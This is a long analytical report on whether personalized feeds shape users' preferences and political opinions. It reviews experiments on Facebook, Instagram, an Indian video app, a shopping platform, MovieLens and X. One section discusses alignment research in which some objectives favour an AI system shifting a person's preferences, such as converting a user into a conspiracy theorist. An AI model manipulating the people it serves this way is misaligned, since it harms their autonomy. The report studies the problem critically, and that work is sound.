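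A user could instead leave for another platform. But *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (2022) argues that competition has an ambiguous effect on users' wellbeing when platforms learn from their data. A platform's recommendations depend partly on data from its other users, so what she gains by moving depends on which platforms other users choose.

For the chance to leave to restrain a company, the company must also care about losing the user. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts the economist's explanation of why Nigeria's railways performed so badly despite competition from trucks. Businesses with cargo to ship, potentially the most vocal customers, soon switched to trucks. The government owned and subsidized the railways, so their managers didn't care much about the lost revenue, and they no longer heard complaints from those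 customers. A user who switches to a platform's own unpersonalized feed still sees its advertisements, so the company loses less than it would if she left the platform.

### Learning from those who stay

People who leave the platform also stop supplying data, and those who switch to its unpersonalized feed no longer show how they would respond to personalized recommendations. The system therefore learns from the people who keep using the personalized feed.

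*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem for systems such as speech recognizers. If a recognizer often misunderstands people with a minority accent, some of them give up on it. The next version has fewer of their recordings to learn from and may understand them even less. In one of the paper's simulations, a model initially serves two equally large groups about equally well. One group loses a few users by chance, retraining then favours the other group, and after 500 rounds almost nobody from the first group is left in the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that developers may find this hard to detect because the people the recognizer fails are no longer in its data.

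In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in logs of about 410 million interactions on a large music service. Close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche music left, defined as 30 days without activity, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that poor recommendations made the niche listeners leave. However, people who left had tended to click on items further down their lists, which suggests that the top recommendations suited them less well.

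Shashidhar and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which users return more often when the system identifies their tastes correctly and less often when it doesn't. They proved that if the majority and niche groups are hard enough to tell apart, participation moves towards the majority once its share of users exceeds a threshold, and under a further condition the niche group disappears completely. In one simulation the threshold was 35%, so the niche group vanished even when the groups were equally large. In another, both groups' participation rose for a while before the niche group's began to fall, so a company could see growth in both groups shortly before losing one of them.

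The users in that model have fixed tastes. If tastes can change, and change more easily in some people than in others, the people who leave are the ones whose tastes resist change. Suppose 100 users all start with an ideal of 0.2. The tastes of 80 change as in the example, and those of the other 20 don't change. The company shows everybody the shares in the table. After two weeks the feed shows 0.40, which the 80 rate at 0.90 and the 20 rate at 0.80, so average satisfaction is 0.88. The 20 then switch to the unpersonalized feed, which they rate at 0.85, and their departure raises the average for the personalized feed to 0.90. Being able to leave has protected the 20, but the company's data now come entirely from people who have learned to like more outrage.

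A company may also misread the effect of departures. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows that a new algorithm gradually changes the mix of users until arrivals and departures balance again. Tests during this transition give biased estimates of the algorithm's long-run effects, and companies often run them soon after the change. If a more aggressive feed drives people out slowly, an early test could miss much of the loss of users.

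Companies can correct for some of this. Hashimoto and colleagues train a system to do well for whichever group it serves worst, without needing to know who belongs to which group, and minority users of a text-completion tool were more satisfied with the result. But this method is meant to help people the system serves badly, and a user whose tastes have moved to match the feed doesn't look badly served.

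### Whose preferences should count

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* explains that, in economics, choosing one option over another reveals a preference for it. By this standard, the user who stays for ten weeks has shown ten times that the personalized feed is better for her. To say that the feed has harmed her, we need a reason to give her earlier preferences some authority over her present ones.

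The philosopher Jon Elster examined a related problem in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a 1983 book. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If what matters is satisfying desires, he loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so it seems wrong to justify keeping them from him by pointing to his preferences. Elster called preferences that people adjust to what is possible "adaptive preferences". He also observed that if preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't decide what to do by aiming to satisfy them. The user in the example is close to this limit, because her satisfaction stays at 0.90 however much outrage she gets.

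Unlike the fox, who adapts to something he can't have, she adapts to something a company keeps giving her, and the company profits from the change.

The economist Amartya Sen found that people in severe poverty may lower their expectations to cope, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*. Someone who is hungry and ill can then report being fairly satisfied, so Sen concluded that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well a life is going. He preferred to look at what people are able to do and be.

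This gives us a standard that the feed can't change, but somebody has to decide what it includes. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns quotes Serene Khader's definition of an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed under conditions that don't favour flourishing, and wouldn't have formed under better conditions. A taste for a feed that keeps someone awake until three every night might qualify, but a taste for political quarrels probably wouldn't, even if a feed had caused it. Khader also warns that outsiders often see adaptive preferences where there are none, for example because they misunderstand a trade-off that someone has made.

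*In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that we can identify these by how the person herself appraises them. A retired runner who comes to love swimming, for example, may be glad of the change. This test respects people's own judgment. Under it, changes caused by feeds would also count as rational if people welcomed them. But if ten weeks of a feed can change what a person wants, it may also change how she appraises her wants. It would be more informative to ask her at the start whether she would like to become a person who wants a feed that is 70% outrage.

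In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight rules that an AI system could follow when people's preferences can change, and found flaws in all of them. Under one rule, the system judges each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment, which is also how the user in the earlier example decides whether to leave. The paper applies this rule to Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing them to him scores −100 points the first time and +100 every time after that. The total is positive once he has seen them three times, so over three or more showings the rule favours converting him.

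Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but only if the system learns them before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it learns them afterwards, the rule favours keeping him one, even if he later begins to have doubts. Likewise, if someone has spent five years on a personalized feed before anybody records what she wants, the rule favours the preferences she has by then. A third rule uses the preferences people would have developed without the system, much like the "natural" baseline that Carroll and colleagues used in 2022. Under this rule, the system would not aim to help people improve on those preferences.

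The most cautious rule in the 2024 paper allows a system to act only if every self the person could become would prefer the result to having no system. With an exit option, only the current self's preferences count. To apply the cautious rule to the example, we can treat the unpersonalized feed as having no system. The original user accepts any share of outrage from 0.05 to 0.35, and her week-ten self accepts any share from 0.05 up. If these were the only two selves, the limit would stay at 0.35 permanently instead of loosening every week.

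But the unpersonalized feed could also change her tastes. If it did, a few months of it would leave her with an ideal of almost exactly 0.05, and she would then reject nearly any increase in outrage. The rule would therefore forbid nearly every version of the personalized feed, including the one her original self slightly preferred. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that their rule often permits only inaction, and suggest that when it does, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

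## What happens when people are moved off a personalized feed?

The woman in the earlier example lost most of her taste for outrage within three weeks of switching feeds, but real people may not change back so quickly. Several research teams have run experiments that removed personalization for large numbers of users. In the largest experiments on social media, people's behaviour changed a lot, but their survey answers showed no change in political attitudes.

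### Three months on a chronological feed

The best-known experiment took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the others on the usual algorithmic feed. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

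The researchers recruited adults in the United States through an invitation at the top of their feeds. They asked participants to answer five surveys, share records of their activity on the platform, and allow tracking of their internet use elsewhere (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). In a sister experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, only 1.3% of the 14.6 million users who saw the invitation consented. The researchers weighted their results so that the sample resembled the platform's ordinary users in predicted politics, number of friends, political pages followed and days active. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how easily someone changes their mind.

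The participants were also unusually heavy users. Those who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user in the US, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The chronological feed therefore cut their time by about 21% (1.37 / 1.73 = 0.79). Iyer gives the cut as 73%, but that figure compares the algorithmic group with ordinary users. Some of the time went to other apps. Iyer reports that the chronological group spent 36% more time on TikTok (about 2 extra hours over the whole study) and 20% more on YouTube (about 6 extra hours).

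What they saw changed too, and not always for the better.

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

These changes are relative. For example, content from untrustworthy sources rose from roughly 2.6% of a Facebook feed to 4.4%. People also spent less time scrolling. If they scrolled at the same speed as before, then in total they saw about 55% fewer uncivil posts and 9% fewer political posts, but 34% more posts from untrustworthy sources.

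The chronological feed was also less partisan. On Facebook, posts from sources that shared the user's politics made up 48.1% of the feed, compared with 53.7% of the personalized feed, and posts from the opposing side made up 18.7%, compared with 20.7%. Posts from moderate friends and sources with mixed audiences made up a larger share of the chronological feed.

After three months, the researchers found that the chronological feed had made no significant difference to issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge, or whether people said they had voted. Issue polarization is disagreement over policy, and affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The researchers had expected the feed to reduce both, but also to leave people knowing less about the campaign and taking less part in politics.

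The Facebook experiment found no significant difference, but the number of participants gives a rough idea of how large a difference it could have missed. If 23,000 people had formed two equal groups and all of them had answered the survey, a simple comparison would have had a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.03 s.d., or about half a point on the 100-point scale used earlier, with an s.d. of 20. Weighting and dropouts make the real estimates less precise, while adjusting for people's earlier answers can make them more so. I would guess that the experiment could have detected an average change of one or two points.

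Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, suggested that the null result may have occurred because three months was too short, because people had already used these platforms for many years, or because they also get political information elsewhere. Iyer reports that the team also pointed out that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds. If a friend reshares a post that the algorithm showed him, it can still reach the participant's chronological feed.

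The changes in content may also have offset each other. If uncivil posts and false stories both make people colder towards the other party, a feed with fewer uncivil posts but more false stories might leave their feelings about the same. The experiment tested these changes together, so it can't show what removing uncivil posts alone would do. However, two sister experiments removed reshared posts and showed about a third less from like-minded sources, respectively, and neither change had a detectable effect on polarization.

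Some people also doubted the studies because Meta was involved. The company could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academics had the final say over what they published. Michael Wagner, a professor whom the project appointed as its independent observer, called the studies rigorous but thought Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

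### Emergency measures in the comparison feed

One of the two feeds being compared changed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election. Meta intended the changes to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible as false stories of voter fraud spread. Guess and colleagues hadn't mentioned the changes in their article.

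Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to count views of links to more than a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. In the experiment, the algorithmic feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one (the same gap as the 68.8% increase, but calculated relative to the chronological feed). They argued that the emergency measures may have caused a considerable part of that gap, so the result does not establish that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

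We can roughly estimate how much of the gap would remain without the measures. For every 100 untrustworthy posts on the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed had about 59. If the measures had lowered this number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78. But Bagchi and colleagues saw the drop only during the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, which suggests a figure nearer 68. To account for the whole gap, the measures would have had to cut untrustworthy content by around 73% during those 51 days.

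This is only a guide, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. The 24% is also uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues note that false stories about the election may have surged at the same time, in which case the measures had a larger effect than the measured drop. The public doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each did.

Guess and colleagues replied that their results applied to "the feed-ranking algorithm used by Facebook at the time of the study" and that their conclusions still stood, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Their article had already said that a different ranking system might have given different results. Wagner said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Meta told the editor of *Science* that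 it had been forthcoming about the changes.

I think the criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the findings about attitudes. With the ordinary algorithm, the two feeds would have differed less in how much untrustworthy content they showed, so that content would have been less likely to produce a difference in attitudes. But the feeds could have differed more in other content. If the measures also made the algorithmic feed less inflammatory overall, people who left Facebook's ordinary feed would have avoided more inflammatory content than the participants did.

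The dispute also exposes a problem with studying live platforms. Guess and colleagues registered their design in advance, but companies don't register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues don't accuse Meta of misusing this freedom, but they warn that a company could conceivably improve its algorithm while it knows that researchers are watching.

### Random posts for two million people

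The Indian experiment avoids some of these difficulties. Kalra compared the two million app users who got random posts with six million who kept the personalized feed. She didn't have to rely on volunteers, because users had agreed to experiments in general when they accepted the app's terms and didn't know they were in this one. The experiment also took place in a calmer period than a US election. Most people on the app follow few accounts, so those accounts couldn't recreate their old feed in the new one, as they could on Facebook.

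Her main results cover the first month, from 10 February to 10 March 2023, and a much smaller group than eight million. She analysed 231,814 people who used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts the previous December. About 63,000 of them had the random feed. These are the averages per person:

| First month | Personalized feed | Random feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
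| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Toxic posts shared per 100 viewed | 4.0 | 4.7 | +18% |

(The last row averages each user's own rate, so dividing one row by another won't give the same figure.) Time on the app fell by 35%, from nearly seven hours a month to about four and a half.

Kalra counted a post as toxic if Google's Perspective software scored its text above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. She chose the low threshold of 0.2 by comparing the software's ratings with those of Hindi-reading students. Measured by the scores themselves instead of a cut-off, toxicity fell by 14%.

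Toxic posts made up 6.8% of what a typical user saw on the random feed, only slightly less than the 7.4% on the personalized one. Much of the 27% fall came from people using the app less, especially those who had previously seen the most toxic posts. That group viewed 23% fewer posts of any kind, while those who had seen the fewest toxic posts didn't cut back.

Kalra has since retitled the paper, and her April 2026 CV still lists it as a working paper. The abstract of her February 2026 Oxford Internet Institute talk, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, still gives the 27% figure and attributes it mainly to reduced use by people more interested in toxic content.

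Some of these people apparently turned to other video apps. In a survey of about 8,400 users after the experiment, those who had previously been most exposed to toxic posts reported spending more time on such apps if they had been given the random feed. The evidence is weak, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. If the difference is real, the random feed partly shifted their exposure to other companies' feeds, which are probably personalized too.

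### Why Kalra thinks tastes are hard to move

Views of toxic posts fell by 27%, but shares fell by only 20%, because people shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts they still saw. This fraction rose most among those who had seen the most toxic posts before. Kalra infers that these users knew what they wanted and picked it out of a feed that contained less of it.

She also built a model to estimate how far the feed influences what people share. Let $s$ be the fraction of a user's shared posts that are toxic, $q$ the fraction of her feed that is toxic, and $p$ the fraction she would share if she followed only her own taste. Then

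$$s = q^{\theta}\, p^{\,1-\theta}$$

where $\theta$ measures the feed's influence. In the model, the feed influences a user by suggesting what other people like her consider acceptable. If $\theta$ is 0, she ignores it. If $\theta$ is 1, she copies it exactly.

Kalra estimates that $\theta$ is about 0.16. Suppose a user's taste and her feed both start at 10% toxic, and the feed then drops to 5%. If she copied her feed, the toxic portion of what she shares would also drop to 5%. With $\theta$ at 0.16, it drops only to about 8.9%.

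The estimate has a standard error of 0.058, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.27. Even at the upper end, a person's own taste accounts for most of what she shares, but the interval also suggests that one month of a different feed can have some influence.

The model assumes that $p$ never changes, so the estimate doesn't show that it never does. Kalra measures users' tastes by what they shared before the experiment, when they were already using a personalized feed. If a year on that feed had given someone a taste for abusive posts, the model would count that taste as her own. The result is therefore evidence that people's tastes don't quickly follow a change in their feed, but it provides little evidence about where those tastes came from.

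The higher rate of sharing has other possible explanations. Someone who likes to send a few political posts to a WhatsApp group each week may share a larger fraction of them when she sees fewer, to keep up her usual number. This also suggests a stable habit, but it may have more to do with her friends than with a taste for abuse. The random feed may also have shown users different kinds of toxic posts, some more worth sharing than the ones the algorithm used to choose.

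### One month of behaviour, eleven months of treatment

A month is long enough to see people get bored and leave, but it may not be long enough to see their tastes change, particularly if tastes change as slowly as friendships or hobbies do. A person who misses her old posts in February might have stopped looking for them by August, in which case her rate of sharing toxic posts would fall back, or she might have left the app. Kalra's figures for the first month can't show which of these happens, and she planned to use data from later months to study the long-term effects.

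The attitude survey partly fills the gap because it came after about eleven months of random posts. It ruled out differences of 5 percentage points or more. For a question that splits people evenly, 5 points is 0.1 standard deviations, so the Facebook experiment could probably detect smaller changes than her survey could. Only around 40% of the people she contacted by phone responded. By the time of the survey, many of those with random posts had spent less time on the app, so they had seen fewer of the posts whose effect she was trying to measure.

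The plan for the experiment also changed. In her registration, *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media* (2023), Kalra planned to assign four million users by village or urban neighbourhood over about a month. According to the paper, she assigned eight million people individually and kept the random feed until December. The change doesn't undermine the random assignment, and assigning individuals normally gives more precise estimates. But the registration listed many outcomes, including wellbeing and addiction, and didn't single out toxic posts. The choice of toxicity as the headline result therefore deserves somewhat less weight than if she had committed to it beforehand.

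Kalra used her model to simulate feeds that mix random and personalized posts. When 60% of the feed was random, people with a taste for toxic posts shared fewer of them mainly because they saw fewer. When 80% was random, more of the reduction came from those people leaving the app. A partly random feed might therefore keep more users than a fully random one, although the simulation again holds their tastes fixed.

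### Shoppers who searched instead

People who lose a recommender may look for the same things by other means. In *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this using an experiment with 555,800 customers of a large shopping platform. The experiment turned off homepage personalization for some customers but left the search bar in place. Those customers searched more, and clicked on and bought more of what they found by searching. Some of the increase came from people who would otherwise not have searched at all.

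The results depend on the type of product. In categories such as clothing, customers saw 90% fewer recommendations and searched for 9% more products. Customers who had previously shown an interest in a category typed longer and more specific queries, apparently because they already knew what they wanted. Losing the recommendations didn't change the searches of those who had shown no interest. This fits Kalra's account of people who already have their own tastes.

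But the unpersonalized homepage also showed people about 300% more groceries and furniture, and they searched for 20% more products in those categories. Their queries became more general, for example naming a type of product instead of a particular item. Yuan and colleagues call this "demand formation", in which a customer who hadn't been thinking about chairs sees several and starts looking for one.

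So a recommender can influence what people look for without knowing anything about them. It isn't clear that their preferences changed in the sense used here, since a picture of a chair might only have reminded someone that hers was broken. Still, the result is evidence that the unpersonalized version isn't neutral. Turning off personalization can replace an influence tailored to each customer with one that is the same for everybody.

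Search was a realistic substitute for these shoppers because many of them were looking for something specific. On the Indian app, people shown random posts also searched more, but only 0.01% of the posts they viewed came from search. People who open an app to browse can't easily search for posts they don't know about.

### Beliefs about films

A recommendation can also change what a person expects to like. Film sites often show a predicted rating next to each title. *The Value of Recommender Systems* cites research from 2003 in which false predictions raised or lowered people's ratings of films they had already seen.

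In *The Value of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial film site, to separate this effect from the effect of bringing a film to someone's attention. For each user, they took the 750 films the site predicted that person would like most and split them at random into three sets of 250. The site could recommend films from the first set at the top of the homepage. The researchers asked the user about films in the second set but kept those films out of the recommendations. They neither asked about films in the third set nor let the site recommend them.

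Before and after a recommendation, users said how they expected to rate a film they hadn't seen and how sure they were. Suppose a user expects to give a film 3 stars and the site predicts she will give it 4. If her expectation rises to 3.5 after the site recommends the film, but stays the same for similar films it didn't recommend, the recommendation has changed her belief. If she only becomes more likely to watch both the recommended films and the ones in the survey, the cause may be attention alone. The researchers also planned to test whether a recommendation makes people surer how they would rate similar films.

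This design can detect a kind of influence that the Facebook surveys couldn't. Those surveys asked about politics, on which most adults have years of experience and many sources of information. Expectations about an unseen film are much easier to influence, because the person has little else to go on. But an expectation is a belief about one film, and a person who changes it may keep the same taste in films, such as a preference for comedies.

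The experiment randomizes films instead of people, so every participant still gets personalized recommendations. It can show the effect of an individual recommendation, but not the effect of giving up personalized recommendations.

### Leaving Facebook altogether

Researchers can also look for a platform's influence by removing the whole platform. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason et al., 2024), part of the same election project, reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers randomly chose some users to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote, then compared the groups on knowledge, polarization, trust in the election, political participation and choice of candidate.

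Deactivation removes the ranking algorithm along with everything else, including friends' posts, groups, advertisements and the follow list. It also stops friends from passing on what their own algorithms showed them, which was a problem in the chronological experiment. Any of these changes could shift attitudes after deactivation, so a shift wouldn't tell us whether an unpersonalized feed on the same platform would have had the same effect. For example, someone who quits Facebook may know less about the news because she no longer sees her friends' links, which a chronological feed would still show her.

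People who deactivate may also replace one personalized feed with another, such as TikTok's, as some participants in the chronological experiment partly did.

Surveys of attitudes may also miss the most serious effects. Kalra cites research by Müller and Schwarz, which found that anti-immigrant hate crimes fell when something outside users' control reduced their social media use. Very few people commit such crimes. If a platform pushed one user in 100,000 towards violence and didn't affect the rest, a survey of 20,000 people would probably include none of the affected users, and the average attitude would hardly change.

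### What a null result can rule out

Judging by the Facebook experiment, someone who switches to a chronological feed for a few months to become less hostile to the other party shouldn't expect much change. If leaving the algorithmic feed made typical users much less polarized that quickly, an experiment of that size would very probably have detected it.

People's attitudes could change in opposite directions and still average out to almost no change. On the Indian app, for example, the random feed reduced some people's exposure to toxic posts and increased other people's. If attitudes had followed exposure, they would have softened in the first group and hardened in the second, and the average might not have changed. To check for this, researchers have to compare attitudes within each group, which requires a larger survey.

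These experiments also can't show what would happen if everyone switched, as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out about Guess and colleagues. An algorithm that rewards angry posts gives people a reason to write them, and those posts also reach users with chronological feeds.

Neither team offered people the same posts before and after the experiment, which would have measured their preferences directly. Kalra's rate of sharing comes closest to a direct measure, but the posts people were shown changed along with the feed.

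The hardest thing to infer from a null result is whether the feed had influenced people earlier. Suppose that years of personalized posts have made users 6 points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and that this effect fades by 20% a month after they leave the feed. After three months, they will have warmed by about 2.9 points, or 0.15 standard deviations if one standard deviation is 20 points. The Facebook experiment would almost certainly have detected that. If the effect fades by only 2% a month, they will have warmed by less than 0.4 points, or about 0.02 standard deviations, which the experiment could easily have missed. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large influence that fades quickly, but hardly any evidence against a large influence that lasts.

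Three months off the feed will probably change little for someone who has used it for years, whether its influence is lasting or nonexistent. For a new user, the difference matters a great deal. If the feed has no influence, an unpersonalized option has nothing to protect her from, but if the influence is large and lasting, choosing that option on her first day could spare her all 6 points. To find out which is true, researchers need to put people on an algorithmic feed who didn't have one before. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, and participants' political opinions shifted.

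## Why did turning on X's algorithm change opinions when turning it off did not?

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab, so Gauthier and colleagues could test the two feeds without the company's help. They paid people to use only one tab for seven weeks. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

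### Two experiments in one

The survey company YouGov recruited the participants from members of its US panel who said they used X at least several times a month. They answered a first survey in July 2023 and were randomly assigned to one of the two feeds with equal probability. They got two reminders to stay on that feed, and were paid $2.50 if they did so and answered a second survey about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people finished.

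The study assigned feeds at random, regardless of which feed people already used. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 had to turn the algorithm on and 626 stayed where they were. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 had to turn it off and 1,918 stayed. Each comparison is between people who switched and people who stayed after starting on the same feed, so each is a separate randomized experiment.

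The researchers couldn't see which tab most people were using, so they asked. In the second survey, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, though they had a small financial reason to exaggerate. A few hundred participants also installed a browser extension that recorded their feed setting, and 89% of them were on the assigned feed. The extension only worked on desktop computers, so it didn't record phone use. The main results group everyone by the feed they were randomly assigned, and estimates for the people who said they complied were very similar.

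People who had to switch were slightly more likely to drop out than people who didn't (22.7% versus 20.9%). The researchers recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropouts don't explain the results.

### Opinions moved in one direction only

After seven weeks, people who had turned the algorithm on gave more conservative answers than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who had turned it off answered much like those who kept it.

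| | Chronological throughout | Algorithm turned on | Algorithmic throughout | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| No positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

The figure for priorities is an average score for how much people prioritize issues that matter to Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime, over other issues. The other figures are percentages of people. Turning the algorithm on raised the three figures by 4.7, 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points, while turning it off changed none of them by more than about 1 point.

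Testing many answers separately will turn up some differences by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 55th percentile. Turning the algorithm off moved the index 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction, which is well within the range of chance.

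Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, called these effects small by the usual conventions but noted that they appeared after only seven weeks, while people use such feeds for years (Dolan, 2026, *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*). Years of use would not necessarily multiply the effects. In the table, people who had just spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed gave roughly the same answers as people who had been on it all along. If the effect kept growing, the long-term users should have been further to the right. But the two groups differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that most of the effect occurs early.

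Party loyalty didn't change when the algorithm was turned on or off. On a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization, the estimates were −0.004 s.d. for turning it on and 0.002 s.d. for turning it off, precise enough to exclude changes of more than about 0.04 s.d. This agrees with the null result on Facebook and Instagram. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about parties, they would have found no political effect of X's algorithm.

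Most of the shift apparently came from Republicans and independents. Democrats' answers hardly changed, although the sample is too small to compare the groups reliably. Ekaterina Zhuravskaya, another of the researchers, said in T-invariant's interview *Social Networks* that it is very hard to convince people of something they are sure is false, and that persuasion mostly works on people in doubt. This explanation fits less well with the effect on views of the Trump investigations, which was concentrated in answers that few people gave. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect acted on Trump's more loyal supporters. These supporters probably had little doubt about him, so the feed may have given them new arguments for a position they already held.

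### What the algorithm added to the follow list

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts each person would see under either tab. The researchers then used Llama 3, a language model, to label about 270,000 posts from each feed by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
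| From conservative activists | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| From liberal activists | 12.9% | 16.1% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The algorithm made conservative posts more common, but liberal posts still outnumbered them by nearly two to one in this sample. The largest change was in news posts, whose share fell by more than half. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 without the algorithm.

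The algorithm promoted both conservative and liberal activists, but only the conservative ones gained followers. Among people who started on the chronological feed and let the researchers see whom they followed, those who turned the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations) and more conservative activists (by 0.18). They followed liberal accounts and news outlets about as much as before. Zhuravskaya treats the difference as indirect evidence that right-wing posts hold people's attention better. She adds that one can't tell from the experiment whether X designed its algorithm to favour the right or only to maximize engagement, with the same result.

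New follows change the chronological feed too. The researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had turned the algorithm on with those of people who hadn't. Posts from conservative accounts made up about 24% of the first group's feeds, compared with about 15% of the second group's. The two groups' feeds hadn't differed in this way before the experiment.

Following a few more accounts can have a large effect because a chronological feed shows more posts from accounts that post more often. If someone follows 100 accounts that each post once a day, and then adds five activists who each post ten times a day, the activists will be under 5% of the accounts she follows but will write a third of the posts in her feed.

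The 9-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end of the experiment, and if they were typical of all participants, fewer than 150 of them had started on the chronological feed.

Suppose the woman with the two tabs, from the start of this report, tries "For you" for two months, follows five activists she discovers there, and then goes back to "Following". X stops choosing posts for her, but she still sees the activists' posts because she now follows them. The setting works as X describes it, but her feed is different from the one she had before, an effect Zhuravskaya calls a ratchet.

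No participant turned the algorithm on and then off again during the experiment. Each kept one assigned feed for all seven weeks, so the people who followed new activists were not the ones who turned the algorithm off. Several summaries obscure this distinction. Nature Asia reports that the effects last after the algorithm is gone, T-invariant's introduction describes participants who went back to the chronological feed, and *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* gives a similar account. The claim that turning the algorithm off doesn't undo its effects is an inference from two separate findings: people who turned it on followed new accounts, and people who turned it off after long use didn't end up following noticeably fewer conservative accounts.

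The inference is reasonable, because people seldom unfollow accounts. It is also consistent with the feeds of people who ran the extension. Turning the algorithm on raised the share of conservative posts they saw by 0.35 s.d., while turning it off did not significantly change that share. But turning the algorithm off did bring back a lot of news from both liberal and conservative outlets, and seven weeks of extra news didn't change opinions on the subjects in the survey.

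The opinions could also have lasted regardless of which accounts people followed, just as a false belief can outlast the story that caused it. The experiment can't separate this possibility from the effect of the newly followed accounts.

### Is the asymmetry real?

A significant result in one group and a null result in another don't prove that the two effects differ, since the second could be a real effect that the experiment missed. Gauthier and colleagues put formal tests of symmetry in their supplement, and their main estimates allow a rough one. If turning the algorithm off simply undid what turning it on does, the index would have moved by −0.124 s.d. It moved by +0.017, so the gap is 0.141. The published P values imply standard errors of about 0.043 for turning on and 0.023 for turning off. The two estimates come from different people, so

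$$\frac{0.124 + 0.017}{\sqrt{0.043^2 + 0.023^2}} \approx 2.9$$

If the effects were truly equal and opposite, chance would produce a gap this large only about 4 times in 1,000.

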